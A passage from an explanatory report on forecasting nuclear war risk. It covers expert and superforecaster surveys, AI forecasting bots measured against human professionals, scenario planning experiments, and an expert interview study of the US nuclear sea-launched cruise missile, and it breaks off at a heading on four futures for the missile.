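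The median participant also would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is surprising, since second-strike capability depends on keeping them hidden. The participants may have thought that detection would not improve enough to matter, or that leaders would avoid nuclear war even with less secure forces.

In a second survey the researchers asked about six policies. These are the median estimates of how much each would cut the risk of catastrophe, and of how likely governments were to adopt it:

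| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews by all nuclear states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in NC3, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
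| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Treaty to stop making nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

In a failsafe review, a government searches its own systems for ways a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead to a launch. Under the AI policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would jointly develop a way to assess AI models in NC3 and agree not to use the high-risk ones.

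Sceptics replied that some states ignore the hotlines they already have, and that failsafe reviews address accidents, which in their view add little to the danger. Ending the president's sole authority was the most divisive proposal. About 8 percent of experts and 11 percent of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because it could slow a response and make American threats less believable.

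The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters matters when governments or donors decide what to fund. The median expert thought that giving a nonprofit $500 million to promote the crisis network would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15 to 25 percent. If the network would cut a 5 percent risk of catastrophe by a quarter, that 10-point rise lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.125 percentage points. The superforecasters' medians were a rise from 10 to 18 percent, a 15 percent cut and a 1 percent risk, which give a reduction of about 0.012 points, roughly a tenth as much. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, partly because they did not ask about wars far larger than their threshold, and preventing those wars may account for much of the benefit.

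The sample also limits the study. Most participants came from the United States and Western Europe, and very few from Russia, China or the Koreas. Few had worked in government. The researchers acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint and left out most measures that advocates of stronger arsenals would favour.

### The existential-risk tournament

Two years earlier, the institute had run a broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers to humanity, who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war from June to October 2022. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The nuclear questions covered both extreme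 and smaller outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* lists one on whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030.

The gap between the two groups resembled the one in the later study. The median nuclear expert gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance. Only 12 nuclear experts answered, compared with 88 superforecasters.

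When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the two groups had been almost equally accurate on them. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

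The largest errors concerned AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent probability and experts 8.6 percent. Forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate every kind of progress. Planners who use such forecasts for AI in nuclear command should expect the technology to arrive sooner than predicted.

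The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks to 2100 was close to zero. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but so far it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 4 percent to the experts' 8 percent. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

Surveys also differ in the event they ask about. Williams and colleagues converted earlier results into yearly rates, and the same conversion gives the rates for their own survey:

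| Survey and group | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, nuclear experts in Tetlock's study | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, Lugar's respondents | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, tournament experts | Population falls by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, tournament superforecasters | Population falls by a tenth by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
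| 2024, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

Some of the spread is reasonable, since a single explosion is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. But every rate in the table is below the 3.6 percent limit, so the record since 1945 doesn't rule out any of them.

### Estimating escalation step by step

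Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by breaking them into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which assigned a probability to each failure that could contribute to a disaster and then combined the probabilities. The method depends on knowing in advance how a system can fail, and Jackson and colleagues think that AI systems, which work in open-ended settings, often do not meet that condition. A crisis between nuclear powers does not obviously meet it either.

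The Carnegie Endowment ran a similar exercise on war. Its 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, considered crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the probability of it escalating through five further thresholds: 100 additional deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also account for crises that skipped some thresholds.

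Their answers differed by many orders of magnitude, and by as many as twenty for the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state in one crisis with China. The highest estimate was about 1 in 11, and the lowest was about 1 in a billion trillion. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent arrives at 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

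In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain escalation was. Yet each participant's probabilities implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that a crisis ending in an attack on a US state would get there by one particular route. Participants favoured at least five different routes in every scenario. The researchers found no relationship between a participant's field of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was.

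The researchers calculated how much a 1 percent reduction in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. Steps near the top of the ladder mattered most in all three workshops, but participants struggled to name practical ways to make them less likely. The researchers considered a nuclear alert early in the crisis a more promising target. The participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would do so before the 100-death threshold. Past alerts also give analysts some history to study.

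### AI forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting, and they can answer many more questions than a panel of people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams of bots, AI systems that submit forecasts automatically, with professional forecasters. The questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covered events between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

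*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

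Other comparisons give similar results. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. This comparison is limited because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

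Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system that follows the markets will move whenever they do, whereas superforecasters are sometimes right to ignore a dramatic headline. The company also cites Metaculus's reports that professionals had led in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, but Wilson's figures show that the margin had almost disappeared by 2026. The company's stronger objection is that the contests use short-term questions.

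A tie on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. Even people become less accurate the further ahead they forecast. The *Hindustan Times* article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days ahead. Developers can test a bot on old questions by giving it only the information available at the time, but the bot can't learn from this about nuclear attacks, which have not happened since 1945.

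AI systems may also be weaker on the questions that policymakers most need answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post by Scott Alexander based on talks with researchers at the institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers still thought them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. To test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, the institute is using a strategy game in which it can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis. Alexander also notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year,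 and AI did solve one.

### The dispute over numerical probabilities

Defenders of numerical forecasts argue that verbal estimates hide disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30 percent, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly thought the odds were favourable. Williams and colleagues add that readers in a 2018 survey took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Officials who use such phrases cannot tell whether they disagree, and nobody can score their forecasts afterwards.

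Leaders weigh probabilities even when they avoid numbers. The Carnegie Endowment cites a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch, in which the hawks among Kennedy's advisers favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles removed, while the doves favoured whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war. If both groups had stated the likelihoods they were comparing, Kennedy could have seen whether they disagreed about how likely nuclear war was or about how much risk was acceptable.

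Critics reply that giving a number for a unique event implies knowledge that nobody has. Katzenstein and Stein make this case on philosophical grounds. Scouras favours studying the risk of nuclear war but finds existing estimates "all of questionable validity" because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. Asking experts for a range does not fully solve the problem, because people's ranges usually contain the truth less often than they expect. Scouras also objects to multiplying a probability by the number of deaths, because a rare war between states and a more likely terrorist bomb could produce the same result, although they call for different policies.

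The evidence that precision helps comes mostly from questions whose outcomes are soon known. In a 2018 study that Williams and colleagues cite, forecasts from a geopolitical tournament became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories. Those forecasters had been scored many times and could learn from their mistakes. No comparable evidence shows that forecasters can distinguish a 1 percent from a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2045. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would be killed by a Russian nuclear weapon within a month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

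The second objection is that nobody can learn from forecasts in time to be useful if they resolve decades from now, or never. Williams and colleagues tried to address this by asking some questions that resolve in 2026 or 2030, and by using reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the experts' median answer and are scored on how close they come. The experts who best predicted the median forecast of catastrophe gave it a 2 percent probability, while those who did worst gave it 25 percent. But a person can correctly guess what colleagues believe when the colleagues are wrong, and the researchers say the evidence linking this skill to accuracy is limited. The tournament's early results are also discouraging, since accuracy on short-term questions did not predict views on long-term risk. Even so, researchers can learn from slow questions if they keep the records, as they did from Tetlock's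 25-year forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons.

Numerical estimates may be more useful for comparing policies than for judging the danger. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed fivefold, yet both groups put the crisis network first and failsafe reviews second when they ranked the six general policies for funding. A government could act on that agreement without deciding whose risk estimate to believe. It should also consider which policies were on the list, because the list included few policies favored by people who think stronger arsenals prevent war.

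## Scenario planning and the tests of it

Forecasters need questions precise enough to score, and many of the most important questions in nuclear strategy are not. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives the example of China. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But policymakers want to know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades, and that question falls to scenario planners because nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" tightly enough to score a forecast.

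### From RAND to Shell

RAND's analysts first tried to derive a nuclear strategy by calculation, hoping to repeat the success Allied researchers had in using statistics to improve tactics during the Second World War. The solution to their first model was a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers. Most would carry no bombs, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them, and would serve only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The model assigned no value to the pilots' lives.

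Nobody had experience of a war between nuclear powers, so Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, proposed inventing cases and learning from those, which he called "ersatz experience". *The Use of Scenarios*, published by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, explains the technique. An analyst writes out a hypothetical sequence of events, such as a small war that grows into a large one, looks for the points at which a leader has to make a critical choice, and can then follow each branch. Writing down the details makes the analyst consider matters that an abstract argument could skip, such as how one leader's personality would affect a crisis.

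Some critics said that only a paranoid person could invent such plots. The institute answered that planners are paid to think about what can go wrong. Others said that scenarios could be dangerously unrealistic, and the institute replied that nobody knows the future well enough to be sure of that. It wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned analysts not to limit themselves to the most likely events, because many real events would have seemed implausible beforehand.

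*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) uses archives to trace how companies took up the method in the late 1960s and 1970s. The best-known adopter was Pierre Wack, an executive at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, who came across scenarios at the Hudson Institute. His colleagues assumed they would always have access to Middle Eastern oil, and he used scenarios to make them consider losing it. Shell's successful response to the 1973 jump in oil prices made the method famous. By 1981, 38 percent of the 1,000 largest US companies said they used it.

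Wack wanted to change what he called managers' mental models, their beliefs about what causes what. He thought a manager could know a business in detail and still hold dubious assumptions about it. Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's planning group, later studied the history of the method. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he found that most of the benefit came from the decisions people made after writing the scenarios.

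Success stories like Shell's are weak evidence, because companies seldom publicise the scenarios that led them to waste money. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) recounts two more success stories. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron survived Enron's collapse in 2001 because its managers had prepared for scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron. The delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops after its managers considered a scenario about a deregulated global market. An earlier study found that firms using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but stronger firms may be more likely to use them.

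### Building four futures from two forces

Planners have at least 23 ways of constructing scenarios. The standard one produces a two-by-two matrix, and *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes it in eight stages. A defence ministry could use it, for example, when deciding whether to build missile submarines that will serve until the 2080s.

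The planners first fix the question and the time horizon. They then list driving forces, the developments that will shape the future, such as progress in sensors, the size of rival arsenals and the health of alliances. Next they group the forces that influence one another. Better sensors, cheap underwater drones and faster data analysis would all affect how easily an enemy can find a submarine, so they form one cluster. For each cluster they write down two extreme but plausible outcomes. In this case, the submarines might stay hidden, or an enemy might be able to track most of them.

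The planners then rank the clusters by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are, and keep the top two. Something important but predictable, such as the age of the existing fleet, belongs in every scenario. If the top two are whether an enemy can track submarines and the state of arms control, combining them gives four worlds, in which submarines are either hidden or trackable and treaties either exist or don't. The planners write a story for each world, often by working backwards from the end state to what must have happened to produce it.

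Planners then test their plans in each world. A force that relies entirely on submarines might do well in the two worlds where submarines stay hidden and badly in the other two. Adding mobile land-based missiles would cost more and might not be the best choice in any of the four, but it could be acceptable in all of them, which would make it a robust policy. Finally, the planners choose signposts, which are observable developments that would lead them to revisit the decision. One might be evidence that a rival navy had followed a missile submarine for several days.

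A thorough scenario exercise takes a lot of work. For a project on American freight transport, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi held a symposium with a few dozen managers, drafted 12 short scenarios, surveyed people across the industry and then wrote four full scenarios, each with a 12-page brochure and a five-minute fictional newscast set on 2 November 2037.

### Nuclear dangers in 2043

Scoblic used the matrix for his 2023 study at New America, a US think tank. He surveyed 100 professionals with experience in nuclear security, 50 of whom replied. When he asked about the greatest nuclear dangers to the United States, 78 percent put Russia among their top three for the present, but only 24 percent named it as a top danger for 2043. China fell from 50 to 36 percent, although the Pentagon had estimated that China could roughly match the US arsenal by 2035. Respondents worried more about new nuclear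 states for 2043 than for 2023.

Few of the answers mentioned nuclear terrorism. In 2004 both candidates for US president called it their greatest fear, and a year later Lugar's respondents considered a nuclear attack a serious possibility. Experts' worries can evidently change a great deal in twenty years, and 2043 is also twenty years away.

Twenty of the respondents then joined a one-day online workshop. They suggested driving forces, and Scoblic chose two, using their ideas and the survey. One was political polarisation in the United States, since half of the respondents had named political dysfunction there as a major influence on nuclear danger. The other was whether climate change would bring more conflict or more cooperation between countries. Four teams of five each took one combination and worked out a story, which Scoblic expanded afterwards and sent back for comment:

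| | Climate change brings more conflict | Climate change brings less conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **More US polarisation** | *Scarce-Water Reaction*: drought and Iranian weapons work push Israel and Iran to the edge of nuclear war, and Washington has little influence | *The Fog of Life*: the parties cooperate on climate and nuclear power, but deepfakes and misinformation divide Americans on everything else |
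| **Less US polarisation** | *A Fortress on a Hill*: a more united United States leaves its allies to themselves, and Poland, South Korea and Japan build nuclear weapons | *Atoms for the Planet*: climate cooperation leads to shared control of some nuclear fuel and revives arms control talks |

*Fortress* is the least obvious of the four scenarios. Americans become less polarised, but they unite around looking after themselves, and the loss of extended deterrence drives their allies to build nuclear weapons. A planner who had assumed that American unity was simply good for nuclear stability would have reason to reconsider.

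Participants gave the exercise a median score of 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but few said it had changed their opinions about future nuclear dangers. One who reported little change still wrote, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind." Scoblic had no comparison group, and the participants had volunteered, so the ratings may partly reflect an existing liking for such exercises. The day ended after the teams presented their stories, and they did not test a weapon or a doctrine in the four worlds, the stage at which de Geus thought most of the benefit arises.

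### What two axes leave out

Scoblic accepts that a matrix with two forces can look reductive, and says he wanted to stretch people's ideas, not to cover every future. Still, the matrix leaves out many possible futures. Ten driving forces with two possible outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways, but a matrix fixes only two of the forces, and the scenario writers decide the other eight themselves.

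Neither of Scoblic's axes concerns weapons, command systems or the intentions of Russia and China. An official deciding whether to buy a missile, or whether to let AI software into nuclear command, control and communications, would find these only in the details of the scenarios, if at all. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi warn that scenarios may not suit a decision they were not written for. The choice of axes also depends on what worries people at the time. A similar workshop in 2004 might well have chosen terrorism.

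The matrix also requires a story for every box, even if nobody finds it believable. Scoblic's participants struggled to imagine how American politics could become less divided, yet two of the four worlds depended on it. In *Atoms for the Planet*, the change comes after extremists bomb the Lincoln Memorial.

A scenario matrix gives little indication of when events might happen. In *Scarce-Water Reaction*, Israel bombs Iran's nuclear sites in December 2042. Israel actually did so in June 2025, more than 17 years earlier. Scoblic was not making a prediction, but a government that had treated the story as a problem for the 2040s would have prepared too late.

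The ends of the axes may also be too mild. Advocates of scenarios often say that planners will consider more extreme futures if they ask what is plausible rather than what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment by asking people for high and low values for outcomes such as deaths from further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. Some had to give extreme values that were still "probable", some extreme values that were still "plausible", and some "surprising" ones. The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, but the "surprising" ones were more extreme. Planners could therefore widen their scenarios by asking for "surprising" values, though more extreme values are not necessarily more useful.

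### How stories distort probabilities

A war with China that begins with a clash in the Taiwan Strait cannot be more probable than a war with China that begins in any way at all. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that people may still judge it more probable, because a specific story is easier to believe. Each event added to a story makes the whole less likely, though it may make the story more convincing to a reader. A story that needs five events, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, has a probability of only about 33 percent.

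Tetlock found a related error, the unpacking effect, in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked specialists about possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. The futures excluded one another and covered all the possibilities, so their probabilities should have added up to one. When specialists broke the futures into detailed scenarios and imagined each in turn, they raised so many of their estimates that the totals exceeded one. The foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs because they found it easier to take many stories seriously.

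Suppose a planner gives four scenarios a 25 percent chance each. After reading a vivid story about each one, he gives the most gripping 55 percent and the others 35 percent each, for a total of 160 percent. Dividing every figure by 1.6 brings the total back to 100, but leaves the gripping scenario at 34 percent and the others at 22. The quality of the writing has raised his estimate for that scenario by nine points, although he has learned nothing new about the world.

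Defenders of scenarios can reply that some inflation of probabilities is desirable. A specialist who has never thought of a danger gives it no weight, and ought to give it more after imagining it. If the probabilities then add up to more than one, the specialist has failed to lower the other estimates, but the higher estimate for any particular future may still be right. This argument is stronger for neglected dangers than for familiar ones. Nuclear strategists already know the story of a war over Taiwan well, so another vivid version is likely to increase their confidence in it more than their knowledge.

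### What happens to planners' decisions

Kahn and Wack wanted scenarios to improve decisions, so it is fair to test them by their effect on choices. Few researchers have done so. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to a belief among management scholars that laboratory experiments remove the complexity that makes strategy hard.

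Early experiments on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence gave conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as world population. Only Kuhn and Sniezek's study had a control group.

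Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, held three workshops for US transport agencies, which used the results in their planning. Company executives, government planners and other experts judged whether to invest in particular roads, ports and railways over the next 30 years. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after hearing how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

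The experts' overall confidence barely changed. In the first workshop they gave the highest confidence rating to 158 of 343 judgments before the scenarios and 157 afterwards, with 51 judgments losing that rating and 50 gaining it. In the second workshop average confidence was 81.1 percent before and 81.4 percent after. These figures give governments no reason to expect that scenarios will make overconfident strategists humbler.

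Scenarios did influence which investments the experts favoured. After working with a single scenario, the experts in the second workshop changed 71 percent of their judgments. Of the changed judgments about investments useful in that scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Of the changed judgments about investments wasteful in it, 69 percent became less favourable. The result is partly circular because the researchers used the experts' own votes to decide which investments were useful. An armed service could exploit this influence by writing scenarios in which its preferred weapon does well, and officials would then need to ask who wrote them.

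The most confident experts changed their judgments least. In the second workshop, experts changed only 37 percent of the judgments they had held with complete certainty, partly because someone who is already certain cannot become more so. But if nuclear strategy has as many hedgehogs as Scoblic thinks, a single workshop may have little effect on the people whose views most need testing.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four ways of funding 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to pay for specific projects immediately. The experts chose it in 65 percent of cases before the scenarios and still chose it in 50 percent afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options, which set money aside for particular regions but not for named projects, rose from 12 to 23 percent. This shift toward flexibility is the most encouraging result for nuclear planners, who have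 to commit money decades ahead.

None of the workshops had a control group, and people who answer the same questions twice often change some answers anyway. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible funding options, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The experts were not responsible for the decisions. Phadnis and colleagues add that they tested a single use of scenarios, whereas Shell used them continually.

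*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment with 252 graduate management students that compared scenario planning with traditional planning tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way, for instance as lives saved instead of lives lost. It also improved decision quality, but the students rated that themselves.

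Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, had people recommend a strategy for managing a fishery using either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, largely because it paid more attention to the worst futures. Paying more attention to the worst futures would not settle an argument about nuclear forces, because schools of nuclear strategy disagree about whether the worst future is an enemy who thinks he can win or an accident with a large arsenal.

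*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and to switch. Imagining these futures helped less when a player had been very successful with the old strategy. Many nuclear strategists believe that deterrence has succeeded for eighty years, so scenarios may help them less too.

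*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), a study of four companies, found that participants tended to rely more on intuition after scenario planning. This could be good or bad. Intuition works well when people have had plenty of practice with quick feedback, which nobody has had with nuclear war.

Senior officials can also ignore scenarios they dislike. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) summarise a case from NASA in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial flights carrying people were unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios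 and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. In 2020 the private company SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Still, the centre gradually adopted one idea from the rejected scenarios, that it should link NASA with commercial and foreign partners.

### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

Defenders of scenario planning usually argue that it is meant to widen attention, so critics should not judge it by accuracy. Shell's planners spoke of "changing minds, not making plans". This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a planner who has seriously considered four futures still has to divide one budget among them. A RAND study of Chinese strategy, for example, set out four scenarios for 2050, from a "Triumphant China" that dominates most of the world stage, through "Ascendant" and "Stagnant", to an "Imploding China" in crisis. Scoblic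 and Tetlock point out that scenarios covering rise, fall and everything in between give a government little help in choosing a policy.

Their solution is to attach a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each scenario. Each question must pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that a person who saw the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" fails. For "Triumphant China" they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network would have more African viewers than Voice of America. If the forecasts for a whole cluster move in one direction, officials have reason to adjust their strategy, and analysts can then write new scenarios and questions.

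US intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs, but defined them less precisely. In the early 1960s they listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union or China. Scoblic and Tetlock think their version improves on this in several ways. Precise questions leave no room to argue afterwards about what counts as "large". A varied set of questions makes analysts less likely to read too much into a single event. And because forecasters give probabilities, officials can react when the estimated chance of an event rises from 10 to 20 percent, before it happens.

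The proposal depends on finding small questions whose answers help to answer large ones. CSET's *Future Indices*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the problem as a gap between what analysts can measure and what they want to measure. A question is useful only if its answer is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose that Chinese economic growth above 10 percent in 2023 had a 10 percent chance in a world heading towards "Triumphant China" and a 1 percent chance in any other. Such growth would have raised the odds on that world tenfold. The economy in fact grew by about 5 percent, which on these figures should have lowered the odds by only about 9 percent.

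The numbers in that example are invented, and planners would have trouble finding real ones. To judge how strongly a signpost points to a future, they need to know how often such signposts appear on the way to it. Nobody has records of many countries on the way to becoming a triumphant China, so planners have to rely on expert judgment. AI forecasters could make the approach cheaper, but they have been weaker on conditional questions, the kind that link a signpost to a future.

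Timing is a harder problem in nuclear planning than in most fields. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years ahead, so a cluster of questions may give a government only a few years' warning. New missile submarines take much longer to design and build. A navy that learned in 2035 that a rival could track its submarines could not replace them by 2038. It could respond in time only if the government had already paid to keep another kind of force available.

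## A case study of a US nuclear cruise missile

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed attaching forecasting questions to scenarios. In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) tried a version of this on the nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N), which the United States is developing. They did the work at New America, where Scoblic had run his exercise on 2043, and he advised them on forecasting. They interviewed experts, ran a scenario workshop and then collected forecasts.

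### The missile's history

SLCM-N is a low-yield weapon with a regional range. The US Navy plans to put it on attack submarines, which now carry only conventional weapons.

*Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCMN)*, Fink's briefing for Congress, traces the idea to the mid-1980s, when the Navy put nuclear Tomahawk missiles on ships and attack submarines. President George H. W. Bush ordered them removed in 1991, and the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them as redundant. The first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel the project in 2022, but Congress kept funding it.

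Congress has since written the schedule into law. According to The Vanguard USA's *SLCM-N nuclear cruise missile gets $743.6M for prototypes*, the Pentagon must be able to deploy a few missiles by September 2032 and have the system ready for regular service by September 2034. Raytheon won an agreement in November 2026 to develop its design further. Naval Today's *US Navy picks Raytheon to advance development of submarine-launched missile* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $10 billion in development costs through 2031, before most production.

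### Interviews with 18 experts

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia interviewed 18 senior nuclear experts from think tanks and policymaking circles, choosing supporters of the missile, critics and people with mixed views. They asked each expert about 50 questions, then scored the expert from one to five on 19 variables, such as how strongly the expert believed in a gap in US deterrence or feared escalation. A clustering method grouped the experts with the most similar scores first, then merged those groups into larger ones. The researchers had expected two camps but found three.

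Experts in the Confidence group worry most about an opportunistic enemy. They think Russia or China, if losing a conventional war, might use a small nuclear weapon, believing that the United States could respond only with a much larger one or not at all. SLCM-N would give the president a way to respond proportionately within hours, without visible preparations or an ally's permission to base weapons on its soil.

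The Caution group replies that the United States already has low-yield weapons, including a warhead on the Trident missile. These experts say that if adversaries doubt American promises, they doubt Washington's political commitment, and another weapon would not change that. They also point out that a submarine has a limited number of launch tubes, so each nuclear missile would displace a conventional one.

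Experts in the Contingent group want to know what problem the missile is meant to solve. They think its effect depends on choices the Navy has not announced, such as how many missiles it will build, whether submarines will carry them in peacetime, and how much an adversary will be able to see.

The Confidence and Caution groups draw opposite conclusions from the weapon's ambiguity. An adversary could not tell whether a submarine carried nuclear missiles, or whether an approaching cruise missile was nuclear. "Ambiguity is a feature, not a bug," one supporter said, because an enemy who has to assume the worst will be careful. The critics agree that an enemy would assume the worst, but they think this would push the enemy to strike first in a crisis.

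The interviewers also asked each expert to imagine a future in which the missile had the opposite effect from what they expected. Most of the Confidence group found such futures implausible. One said the missile would lose its value only if "catastrophic peace" broke out. Experts in the other two groups were more willing to say that they did not know. The contrast resembles Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes, but the interviews cannot show whose judgment is better.

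Nearly all the groups agreed that the missile would be no cure-all, and most thought it would matter more in Asia than in Europe, where the United States already keeps about 100 nuclear bombs.

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia conclude that the dispute reflects "competing mental models, not disputed facts", but supporters and critics also disagree about some facts. One supporter said that renewed faith in American protection discourages allies from building their own weapons, while a critic doubted that the missile would be decisive for Japan or South Korea. They disagree partly about what Japanese and South Korean leaders think, and researchers could ask those leaders. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia themselves recommend a study of what allies find reassuring, which would be pointless if no facts were in dispute.

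The division into three groups is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers recruited supporters, critics and people in between, and the method will sort any set of profiles into groups. Nobody knows whether another 18 experts would divide in the same way.

### Four futures for the missile

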